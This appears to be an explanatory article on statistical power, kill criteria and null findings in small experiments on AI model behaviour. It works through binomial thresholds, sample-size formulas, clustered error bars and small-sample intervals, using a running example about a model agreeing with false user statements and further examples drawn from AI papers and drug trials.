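# Statistical power, kill criteria and null findings in small AI behaviour experiments

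## What is a kill criterion, and how does it differ from a null finding?

Many experiments on AI behaviour use only a few dozen trials, each of which is one scored response or episode from a model under a stated condition. Before such an experiment, researchers can write down a kill criterion, which is a result or condition that will make them stop work on the hypothesis. Afterwards, they may be able to report a null finding, which is a claim, backed by data, that the effect they looked for is absent or too small to matter. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to come up after a disappointing run.

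Suppose a researcher knows from long records that a model agrees with a user's false statement in 10% of trials. She suspects that a change to the prompt raises this behaviour rate (the long-run share of trials in which the behaviour occurs) to 30%. She first runs a screen of 20 trials under the changed prompt and compares the result with the known 10%. She may then compare the old and new prompts directly, with 40 trials per arm (40 under each prompt). Before the run, she sets her smallest effect of interest, the smallest effect that would change a conclusion or a decision, at an increase of 20 percentage points.

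### The statistical terms

Her hypothesis of no effect is that the changed prompt leaves the rate at 10%. Even if that is true, chance will sometimes produce a high count in 20 trials. The significance level is the probability she will tolerate of rejecting this hypothesis when it is true, usually 5%. With a true rate of 10%, about 13% of screens would show the behaviour in four or more of the 20 trials, and about 4% would show it in five or more, so she needs at least five to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. A count of five or more is a false positive if the prompt does nothing, and a lower count is a false negative if the effect is real. Power is the probability that the planned test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. For a true rate of 30%, power is about 76% here, so roughly one screen in four would miss the effect.

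This is a binomial test, the standard way to compare a count of yes-or-no outcomes with a fixed rate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds the same step into an automated search for model behaviours. An AI agent must fix the test, the baseline rate and the expected direction of the effect before it generates any queries for a new hypothesis, and it keeps the same plan in every later round.

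A confidence interval is a range of true rates compatible with the data. The method for calculating a 95% interval gives one that contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If three of her 20 trials show the behaviour, the interval runs from about 3% to 38%, which includes both 10% and 30%. Her result is non-significant because she cannot reject the hypothesis of no effect, but she also cannot reject the effect she hoped for.

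Preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, design, analysis and decision rules, made before the data exist. How formal it is varies a good deal. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses the word for predictions and decision rules that the researchers wrote to a file before collecting the corresponding data, with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash in the project's own repository. The paper notes that these records are local and that no third party holds them. An outsider has less reason to trust such a record than a public registry, but it may still hold the researcher to what she decided before she saw any results.

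### A rule for action and a claim about the world

In her preregistration, a researcher writes a success criterion, which is the result that will count as support for her hypothesis, and a kill criterion, which is a commitment about what she will do. She can keep or break that commitment, but it isn't a claim that could be true or false, as a null finding is. To claim a null finding, she needs data that rule out an effect as large as her smallest effect of interest. Whether she has such data does not depend on what she does next.

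Suppose three of the 20 trials show the behaviour and her budget has run out, which she had written down in advance as a reason to stop. She stops, but she doesn't have a null finding, because the interval reaches 38% and so doesn't rule out a true rate of 30%. If she had money left and had planned to go on to the 40-per-arm comparison after a middling result, she would have had neither a kill nor a null finding from the same three in 20.

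Suppose the behaviour appears only once. The upper end of the 95% interval is then about 25%, which is below 30%, so if her measurement works, she can claim that this prompt change does not raise the rate by 20 points in this model. If she had planned to stop at a count that low, the result meets her kill criterion and is also a null finding. But she may have suspected both the wording of the instruction and its place in the conversation, and planned to test placement whatever the result for wording. In that case, the null finding on wording is a useful negative result, and she continues with the narrower question of whether placement matters.

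Published AI research also includes hypotheses that were stopped without a null finding. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could recover the state attached to an option that the model had not chosen. The sample met the preregistered requirements, with 293 pairs from 200 families of test items, but the probe stayed near chance, and the researchers closed the hypothesis as "NOT MET". They wrote that they did not yet know whether the information was inaccessible in the activations under those conditions or the probe was unable to read information that was there. They therefore had no grounds to call the information absent, even though their sample was adequate by their own standard.

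A stop rule doesn't have to concern the effect being studied. The feasibility trial *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* used a traffic-light table in which red meant stop and applied if fewer than 20% of eligible patients agreed to randomisation. In the trial, 11% agreed. That is a serious obstacle to a full trial, but it isn't evidence about whether the intervention helps people recover.

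A project can also continue after its hypotheses fail. *Not One Belief* (2026) preregistered two hypotheses about how a language model's confidence behaves when a user tries to mislead it. The first was that the model's stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The second was that an internal measure would predict the model's correctness better than its stated confidence did. The measured advantage was 0.06, with an interval that covered zero. The verdict fixed in advance for this outcome was to continue, even though neither hypothesis had survived. The paper labels the work that followed as exploratory, apart from two later preregistered studies. The second result is not by itself a null finding, because an interval that covers zero may also include an advantage large enough to matter.

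It helps to state exactly what a kill criterion would end. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that go on searching after judging their evidence useless, the stop rule required the researchers to withdraw one claim if their main hypothesis failed in two of three models. They did not have to withdraw it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) lists its failures in a "kill ledger", which separates four full kill criteria, such as the lack of any forecaster that worked at a 5% false-alarm rate, from registered predictions that turned out wrong. This separation lets readers see which failures ended a line of work and which only led to a repair.

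### Annie Duke and the problem of sunk costs

The phrase in this sense comes from *Quit: The Power of Knowing When to Walk Away* (2022) by Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions. Kirkus Reviews quotes her definition of kill criteria as "a list of signals you might see in the future" that mean it is time to quit. She prefers criteria that combine a state with a date. The state is "an objective, measurable condition", as quoted in Charter, a newsletter about work, and the date is the deadline for reaching it. Her favourite example, in The Art of Manliness' *When to Quit*, is the turnaround time on Everest. Climbers leave the last camp at about midnight, and anyone who has not reached the summit by 1 pm must turn back, because climbers who descend later are too likely to be on a dangerous ridge after dark.

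She wants to counter the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to treat time and money already spent as a reason to spend more. She says in the same interview that knowing about the effect does not help much, and neither does asking yourself whether you would start the project today. She credits the psychologist Barry Staw, who began to study escalating commitment in the 1970s, with finding that it does help to choose the signals and the response to them in advance, and to let an outsider make the decision.

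Duke's account carries over to experiments fairly easily. The state is a count of trials that show the behaviour, and the date is a number of trials or the end of a budget. Duke warns about false progress, as when a new PhD takes one temporary post after another and feels each time that a permanent job is close. Similarly, a researcher who has spent three weeks on her test set-up can see the behaviour in 3 of 20 trials, take it as a promising sign, and try one more wording of the prompt.

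Duke's rules, however, help people decide whether further effort is worthwhile, and she does not offer them as evidence that the goal was out of reach. A climber who turns back at 1 pm has not learned that the summit was unreachable that day. Charter quotes Duke's remark that a successful poker player has to "fold some hands that still might have won". In research, the equivalent of folding a winning hand is a false kill, the decision to stop work on an effect that is real and large enough to matter.

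Annie Duke worries far more about quitting too late. In McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, she describes a website where the economist Steven Levitt let people settle hard personal choices by a virtual coin flip. Those who quit were happier two and six months later than those who stayed, and she concludes that anyone who is thinking about quitting has probably waited too long. That may be right about jobs and relationships, but it is weak support for an easily met kill criterion in a 20-trial screen, where chance alone hides a real effect of the expected size about a quarter of the time.

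### Go and no-go decisions

The practice is older than the book. According to PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, firms were already struggling in the 1980s with "Go/Kill" decisions that lacked clear criteria. Drug developers speak of go and no-go decisions, which *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, following Julious and colleagues, defines as hurdles in clinical development that a treatment must clear before work on it proceeds. *Re-formulating Gehan's design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial* describes an early design for cancer trials that had a simple hurdle. Investigators treated a small number of patients and went on only if at least one tumour responded.

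Drug developers openly acknowledge that applying a kill criterion is a decision and that money enters into it. In *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, a project team first proposed to continue if at least eight of 40 patients responded, and the modellers then compared thresholds by the expected financial value of the whole project. A threshold chosen this way will change with the cost of the next trial, even if the drug is the same. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* judges a mid-stage trial by whether it lets investigators make an accurate and informed choice between continuing, gathering more information and stopping, so a trial that ends a programme for good reasons counts as a success.

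### Why the samples are small when model calls are cheap

Language model responses are easier to obtain than patients, so stopping at 20 trials may seem odd. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) puts the marginal cost of an extra response near zero. In its worked example, 1,000 responses give a power above 99.9%, whereas 100 would give about 52% by the same formula.

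That holds for short responses that a program can score. Agent episodes, in which a model works through a task over many steps, cost more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents in BALROG, a benchmark of games and puzzles, call the model at every step, often with a long prompt, and it advises newcomers to start with a small, cheap model. Scoring the episodes can take longer than running them. If a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript, reading all 80 from the 40-per-arm comparison takes over 13 hours, and a second reader doubles the total time.

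These experiments also cover few distinct models. The main experiment in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) used about 103,000 calls across 11 models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 19,200 simulated pairs of players, all drawn from four models of similar size. That many calls or pairs is ample for a claim about the models tested, but for a claim about language models in general, the relevant sample size is closer to 11 or four.

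There can be just as few independent prompts. A researcher who sends one changed prompt 1,000 times learns the rate for that prompt very precisely, but almost nothing about another wording of the same idea. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning sample size by the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the raw number of responses. It adds that model responses vary less than human ones, so a standard power formula applied to them gives a far too optimistic answer.

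The same work warns that when data are easy to collect, researchers are tempted to try analyses until one succeeds and invent the hypothesis afterwards. The same temptation arises when screening prompt changes. If our researcher tries ten useless changes, with 20 trials each, the chance that at least one reaches five is about 36%.

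## How small an effect can a small experiment detect?

A design's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The researcher's 20-trial screen reaches 80% power when the true rate is about 31%, so its minimum detectable effect is about 21 percentage points. Her smallest effect of interest is 20 points, so the screen is roughly adequate.

Her direct comparison is less sensitive than the screen, even though it uses 80 trials in all. In the screen she treats the old prompt's rate as known, but in the comparison she estimates it from 40 trials, so chance affects both rates. She will probably also use a two-sided test, which can detect a fall as well as a rise, so a rise has to be larger to count as significant.

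### The sample-size formula

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a standard approximation for the number of trials n in each arm:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true behaviour rates under the two prompts, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The first term in the square brackets reflects how large a difference must be for her to reject the hypothesis of no effect. The second adds enough margin for 80% of experiments to exceed that threshold when the effect is real.

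For rates of 10% and 30%, the average is 20%. The first term is 1.96 × 0.566, or 1.11, and the second is 0.84 × 0.548, or 0.46. The square of their sum is about 2.46, and dividing by 0.04 (the square of the 20-point difference) gives 61.6. She therefore needs 62 trials per arm, more than the 40 she has planned.

She can also fix n at 40 and solve for the power, as *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* describes for surgical trials. The power is then about 61%. Solving for the difference instead gives a minimum detectable effect of about 26 points, a rise from 10% to 36%.

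| True rate under the new prompt (old prompt: 10%) | Trials per arm for 80% power | Power with 40 trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 686 | 10% |
| 20% | 199 | 24% |
| 30% | 62 | 61% |
| 36% | 40 | 80% |
| 40% | 32 | 89% |

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the rule of thumb that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. Going from a 20-point rise to a 10-point rise here multiplies the sample by only a little over three, because rates closer to zero vary less by chance.

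If she had committed to a one-sided test before the run, as she did for the screen, power at 40 per arm would be about 73%. A one-sided test is legitimate if a fall in the rate would not interest her, but she can't choose the direction after seeing the data.

### How an exact test changes the figures

The formula assumes that the observed difference follows a normal distribution, which is only roughly true when one arm will typically contain about four trials with the behaviour. With 40 trials per arm there are only 1,681 possible pairs of counts, so she can check the approximation by listing them all and adding up the probabilities of the pairs that would give a significant result.

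The result depends on which test she uses. The ordinary z-test divides the observed difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with 1.96. Fisher's exact test treats the total number of trials with the behaviour as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide it at least this unevenly between the arms. If the old prompt produces the behaviour in four of 40 trials, the difference becomes significant at 11 trials under the new prompt with the z-test and at 12 with Fisher's test. If the true rates are 10% and 30%, the z-test has 63% power and Fisher's test has 53%.

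Fisher's test has less power than the z-test because it produces fewer false positives than the permitted 5%. When both true rates are 10%, its false positive rate is about 1.7%, while the z-test's is about 5.9%, slightly above the limit. With Fisher's test, the minimum detectable effect at 40 trials per arm rises to about 28 percentage points. A standard correction that brings the formula close to this test raises the required sample size from 62 trials per arm to about 72.

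The free program G*Power can calculate power for both the z-test and Fisher's test, as *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* describes. A researcher who plans with the z-test and then reports Fisher's test has less power than she calculated, so the preregistration should name the test. With either test, 40 trials per arm are too few if the smallest effect of interest is 20 points.

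### Why repeated samples of one prompt are not independent trials

These calculations also assume the trials are independent. Suppose the 40 trials in each arm come from eight false statements, with five responses to each. If the model is confident that the first statement is false, it may reject that statement all five times, so the researcher learns little from the four responses after the first.

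The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two responses to the same prompt are than two responses to different prompts. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. With m responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective number of independent trials is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

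If ρ is 0.5, her design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so her 40 trials are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. With 13 trials instead of 40, the power formula gives about 24% power to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. Taking 100 responses per statement would give her 800 trials per arm, but these would be equivalent to only about 16 independent ones, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of statements divided by ρ. Using 40 different statements with one response to each would give her 40 independent trials for the same number of model calls as her original design.

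*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent yes-or-no trials is an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets each prompt have its own rate, is more principled. The approximation is still useful for planning, because the researcher is guessing at ρ anyway.

Measured correlations between related answers vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings were equivalent to between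 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions came from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896, and correcting for it widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

The design effect applies when each prompt belongs to only one arm. If the researcher tests the same statements under both versions of her prompt, she gets a more precise estimate of the difference, because a statement that is easy for the model is easy in both arms and cancels out. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its comparisons between models, which all answered the same prompts. Widening the error bars by the design effect would have been a mistake there, because shared prompts call for narrower ones.

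She also has to decide whether to estimate the share of prompts that can trigger the behaviour or the share of responses that show it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published evaluation that collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported 4 flagged prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that can trigger the behaviour runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, which is quite informative. But users receive single responses, and the share of responses that show the behaviour can't be calculated from the number of flagged prompts.

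### Error bars for clustered evaluations

Much recent work on these problems starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Evan Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. He then splits the variance of the average score into two parts, one from differences between questions and one from differences between responses to the same question. Sampling each question K times divides only the second part by K.

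In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness in its output) to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study, and can turn variation between responses, which repeats would average out, into variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

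Questions can come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for these, which add a term to the usual variance for how much scores within a group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 588 passages and 9,622 questions, the clustered standard error was about three times the one that treats questions as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

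His power formula compares two models on the same n questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. The σ² terms are the variances between repeated answers to the same question from models A and B, which answer each question K_A and K_B times. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

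The same formula applies to a comparison of two versions of a prompt. If the researcher uses different statements in each arm, with one response to each, the bracket becomes 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. The formula then gives 59 trials per arm, or a minimum detectable effect of 25 points with 40 trials per arm. These results differ slightly from 62 and 26 because Miller uses one estimate of chance variation throughout. To claim a benefit from pairing or repeated answers, the researcher needs variance estimates from earlier data, which often don't exist for a new behaviour experiment.

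### Intervals for small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that small evaluations have too few observations for this approximation.

The normal 95% interval for three occurrences in 20 trials is 15% plus or minus 15.6 points, so it starts below zero, which is impossible for a rate. For one occurrence in 20, it ends at about 15%, whereas the exact interval ends at 25%, so a researcher who used the normal interval would wrongly rule out rates between about 15% and 25%. If the model shows the behaviour in none of the 20 trials, the normal interval is a single point at zero. When the true rate is 10%, only about 88% of normal 95% intervals from 20 trials contain it.

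Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often different kinds of confidence interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times to estimate uncertainty, also contained the true rate less often than they should.

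For a single rate, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards 50% and always stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For three in 20, both run from about 5% to 36%. They prefer these to the exact interval of 3% to 38%, which is wider than necessary on average. For the difference between two independent rates, they recommend a Bayesian interval because the interval that goes with Fisher's test is also too wide.

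Clustered data are harder to handle. In their simulations, Miller's clustered standard errors did not fix the problem when there were few data points, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own rate achieved the right coverage. That comparison favours the Bayesian model, because they generated the data from the same model. But when they repeated the simulations with true rates that did not match the model's starting assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the normal distribution.

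NIST, the US standards agency, also favours explicit models of this kind. In its report AI 800-3, it fits generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the variation between items along with overall accuracy, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A researcher can fit such a model with only eight prompts, but her estimate of how much results vary between prompts will be imprecise.

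Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider range of methods on samples below 100 and built the results into evalstats, a free Python package that picks a method for the user. For a single yes-or-no rate, it uses the Wilson interval, in agreement with Bowyer and colleagues. It reports no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff he chose partly because his simulations showed that false positives become hardest to control there without losing power. He also warns against the bootstrap. On paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

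For paired yes-or-no data, where the same items appear in both conditions, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval over the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The interval adds one to the number of items that changed in each direction, then applies a formula based on the normal distribution. In his simulations it had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better than the Bayesian method. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over many true rates. A researcher who studies one behaviour at one rate has good reason to care about the worst case.

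The package suits a paired version of the running example, with the same 40 statements under both prompts. Arawjo has not yet validated its intervals for comparisons between separate sets of items. If a language model scores the responses, he also insists on correcting the results against a random sample of human labels, since a model that agrees closely with people can still produce many false positives. This correction requires at least 15 human labels and 50 scored items, so 40 statements would be too few.

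### Criteria that no result can meet

With very few units, even a perfect result may not be significant. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two conditions on the same units by ranking the differences by size and adding up the ranks of the positive ones. If there is no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result, in which all five differences have the same sign, has probability 1/32 in each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. If a preregistration requires a two-sided p < 0.05 from five pairs, no data can meet that criterion.

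*Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026), a study of models that turn compiled programs back into source code, ran into this limit with five blocks of results. A sixth block lowers the minimum possible p-value to 0.03125. The researchers added one after inspecting the first five, so they describe the six-block result as supportive, not as an independent replication. A criterion can also be impossible to meet for other reasons. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), the registered measuring tool failed on most of the inputs, which left three of six hypotheses untestable.

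The same problem can be harder to notice in a larger sample. Suppose a researcher tests 40 statements under both prompts. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, counts only the statements on which the model's behaviour changes between prompts. Five changes in the same direction give an exact p-value of 0.0625, so she needs at least six to get below 0.05. If the new prompt raises the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 20% and never changes a response in the other direction, she would expect four changes and would see six or more in only about 21% of experiments.

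*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studies how often a researcher must repeat a prompt to measure which brands a language model recommends. One dataset has 20 answers about gifts for male relations and 20 about gifts for female relations, but the answers are clustered in only two relations of each sex. Four relations can be labelled as two male and two female in six ways, so a two-sided test that treats the relation as the unit cannot give a p-value below 2/6, or one third. The 40 answers therefore cannot establish a difference between male and female recipients in general, however large the gap is.

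### Power at five and ten repetitions

Many audits of this kind ask a model the same question five times. Żatuchin simulated the simplest such audit, in which one model answers one prompt n times under each of two conditions, and the researcher compares how many brands the answers name. He measures the effect with Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the reverse probability. By convention, a δ of 0.33 is a medium effect and 0.474 is a large one.

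| Effect | Power with 5 runs per condition | Power with 10 runs per condition | Runs per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (δ = 0.33) | 5–10% | 22–32% | 30 or more |
| Large (δ = 0.474) | 15–19% | 43–63% | 15 to 25 |

The power figures are for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of counts. The ranges cover several assumed distributions of brand counts. The last column also includes a t-test on log counts, which did slightly better at five runs. With three runs per condition, the Mann–Whitney test can never reach p < 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three.

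These figures come from the corrected second version of the paper. The first version gave power of 44% and 23% at five runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those figures because no code in the project computed them. All the datasets he reanalyses are from his own research group, and a company he is affiliated with sells a product that uses the protocol. Neither fact counts much against the table, because the simulation uses assumed distributions and is simple enough for others to check. The table covers counts of brands, so its percentages don't carry over directly to yes-or-no behaviours.

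Żatuchin's data also show that a researcher cannot take ρ from someone else's study, because it depends on how much the prompts differ. Differences between prompts accounted for about 85% of the variance in (log) brand counts across 250 different questions to Google's Gemini model, but about 7%, with wide uncertainty, across five versions of a single gift question. Repeated answers therefore add almost no information when the prompts differ a great deal, but quite a lot when they are near-paraphrases. He recommends a pilot run to estimate the variation between prompts and between repeated answers to the same prompt before fixing the number of repetitions.

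### Why significant results from small studies are too large

When power is low, even a significant result can be misleading. A small study reaches significance only if the observed difference is large. If the true effect is smaller than that, only experiments in which chance inflated the difference will reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of this problem. The type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average factor by which significant results overestimate the true effect. The type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign.

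Suppose the changed prompt raises the true rate from 10% to 20%, and the researcher runs 40 trials per arm. There are only 1,681 possible pairs of counts, so the figures below can be calculated exactly, without simulation, by weighting each pair by its probability. With Fisher's test, about 16% of experiments are significant, and the average increase in those experiments is 22 points, more than twice the true 10. Every significant increase under this test is an overestimate, because the smallest one possible is 15 points (none in 40 against six in 40). With the z-test, about 25% of experiments are significant, and the average increase in those is 20 points. Significant decreases are very rare with either test.

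The exaggeration shrinks as power grows. If the true rise is 20 points, Fisher's test has 53% power and the average significant estimate is 26 points, an exaggeration ratio of 1.3. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) reports a ratio of 1.58 at 40% power for a standard comparison of two means. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the clinical trials it examined had a median power of 13%, which implies a ratio of about 2.9. In an extreme example from Gelman and Carlin, repeated in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), significant results from a study with 6% power overestimate the effect by an average factor of 9.7 and have the wrong sign 24% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that, in comparisons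 of language-processing models, exaggeration and sign errors both grow as test sets get smaller and the models get closer in accuracy.

The exaggeration can mislead the researcher in two ways. First, her smallest effect of interest is 20 points, so a true rise of 10 would not change her conclusions, but a typical significant result would make the effect look large enough to matter. Second, if she plans a follow-up around the 22-point estimate, the formula gives 53 trials per arm. She would need 199 to detect the true effect, and with 53 her power is about 30%. The follow-up will probably not reach significance, and she may conclude that the first result was a fluke, even though the effect is real and about half as large as she thought.

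She cannot calculate the exaggeration from her own result, because it depends on the true effect. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking a plausible effect size from outside the study, and they consider finding one the hardest part of the calculation. If she has no outside evidence to use, she can plan the follow-up around her smallest effect of interest instead of the first estimate. She should also report the confidence interval. For four in 40 against 12 in 40, which is just significant by Fisher's test, a 95% interval for the increase (combining the two Wilson intervals) runs from about 2 to 37 percentage points.

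## How are success and kill thresholds set before the run?

The researcher's 20-trial screen already has a success threshold of five, which follows from the 5% significance level. She still needs a kill threshold and a plan for the counts in between, and she can make the choices that determine both before the run.

### From a decision to two thresholds

She starts by listing the three things she might do after the screen, depending on the result: accept that the new prompt raises the rate and start to study why, run the comparison with 40 trials per arm, or stop work on this wording. If every count led to the same next step, she could skip the screen.

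*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports an experiment on a type of failure the researchers call collapse. They planned to include an agent from another vendor, but it never collapsed in a pilot of 120 episodes, so they dropped it under their preregistered stopping rule. They describe the pilot as a directional check with a decision rule, not a significance test. Dropping the agent halved the experiment and left open whether the findings hold for an independent model.

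Next she sets her smallest effect of interest, at 20 points. She should base this figure on the decision she has to make, not on what 20 trials can detect. If a rise of 10 points would not change what she does next, the screen doesn't have to detect it. Often there is no natural figure to start from. Pilot trials, which are small rehearsals for a clinical trial, have the same problem. For these, *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* (Wilson, Hudson and Brown, 2024) suggests starting with the borderline value, at which one would be torn between stopping and going on, and then deciding how far from it the clear cases lie. Her borderline might be a rate of 20%, with 10% clearly uninteresting and 30% clearly worth pursuing.

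Then she chooses how often she can tolerate each mistake. A false success, here a count of five or more when the prompt does nothing, would lead her to spend weeks on an effect that does not exist. A false kill would make her abandon a real effect, and she would probably never find out. In *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022) base this choice on the stakes. They would accept more false positives for a disease that lacks good treatments, and fewer if the next step is a large investment. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose follow-up costs a few dollars can accept more false successes than false kills. The researcher in our example settles on at most 5% for each.

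The thresholds now follow from the binomial distribution. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k occurrences in 20 independent trials is

P(k) = C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials show the behaviour. With p at 10%, adding up the probabilities from the top confirms the success threshold of five. For the kill threshold she sets p to 30% and adds from the bottom. Counts of two or fewer have a total probability of 3.5%, and counts of three or fewer have 10.7%. Five or more is therefore a success, two or fewer is a kill, and three or four falls in the undecided zone.

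Finally, she works out how often each verdict would occur under a range of true rates.

| True rate | Kill (0–2) | Undecided (3–4) | Success (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 15% | 40% | 42% | 17% |
| 20% | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 30% | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 5% | 95% |

These figures assume that she looks at the count only once, after the twentieth trial. A true rate of 20%, only half the rise she cares about, would still produce a success 37% of the time, so a success supports a rate above 10% but not a rate of 30%. A kill at two occurrences is not a null finding by the standard of a 95% interval, because the exact interval for two in 20 reaches 32% and so still includes 30%.

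### What it costs to move a threshold

With 20 trials she can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of another, or more undecided results.

| Kill at | Success at | False success (true 10%) | Undecided (true 10%) | Undecided (true 30%) | False kill (true 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 5 or more | 4% | 28% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 or fewer | 4 or more | 13% | 19% | 7% | 4% |
| 2 or fewer | 6 or more | 1% | 31% | 38% | 4% |
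| 1 or fewer | 5 or more | 4% | 57% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 3 or fewer | 5 or more | 4% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| 4 or fewer | 5 or more | 4% | none | none | 24% |

If she lowers the success threshold to four, power rises from 76% to 89%, but false successes triple. If she raises the kill threshold to three, she drops 87% of useless prompts instead of 68%, which saves further work if she has many candidates. But she would also drop 11% of the prompts that raise the rate to 30%. The last row is the rule many people apply without writing it down, that anything short of significance is a failure.

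The kill threshold for the observed count has to be well below the count she would expect if the true rate equalled her smallest effect of interest. A true rate of 30% gives six occurrences in 20 on average, but if she stopped whenever there were fewer than six, she would abandon a real 30% effect about 42% of the time.

Adding trials usually increases power, but adding only a few can reduce it. With 21 trials, the probability of five or more occurrences is 5.2% when the true rate is 10%, just over her limit. She therefore has to raise the success threshold to six, which lowers power at a true rate of 30% from 76% to 64%. Power doesn't exceed 76% again until she has 24 trials. She should compute the error rates for several sample sizes before settling on a round number.

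### Go, consider and stop in drug trials

Drug developers use nearly the same rule, which Abellan and colleagues trace to Lalonde and colleagues (2007) and Frewer and colleagues (2016). The developers choose two values for a drug's true effect: a lower reference value, the smallest effect that would make the drug worth having, and a higher target value. They continue if they are confident enough that the effect exceeds the lower reference value, and stop if they are confident enough that it falls short of the target. If they can't be confident of either, the result falls in a "consider" zone.

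Frewer (2018), in *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development*, gives the risks that the drug company AstraZeneca typically accepts. They are a 20% risk of a false go, which means continuing when the drug only just reaches the lower reference value, and a 10% risk of a false stop, which means stopping when the drug reaches the target. The 20% risk is less lax than it sounds because a drug at the lower reference value still has some effect. In Frewer's main example, a cancer trial, a drug with no effect would get a go only about 2% of the time. The researcher's lower value of 10%, however, means that the prompt does nothing, so she has reason to accept a smaller false-go risk.

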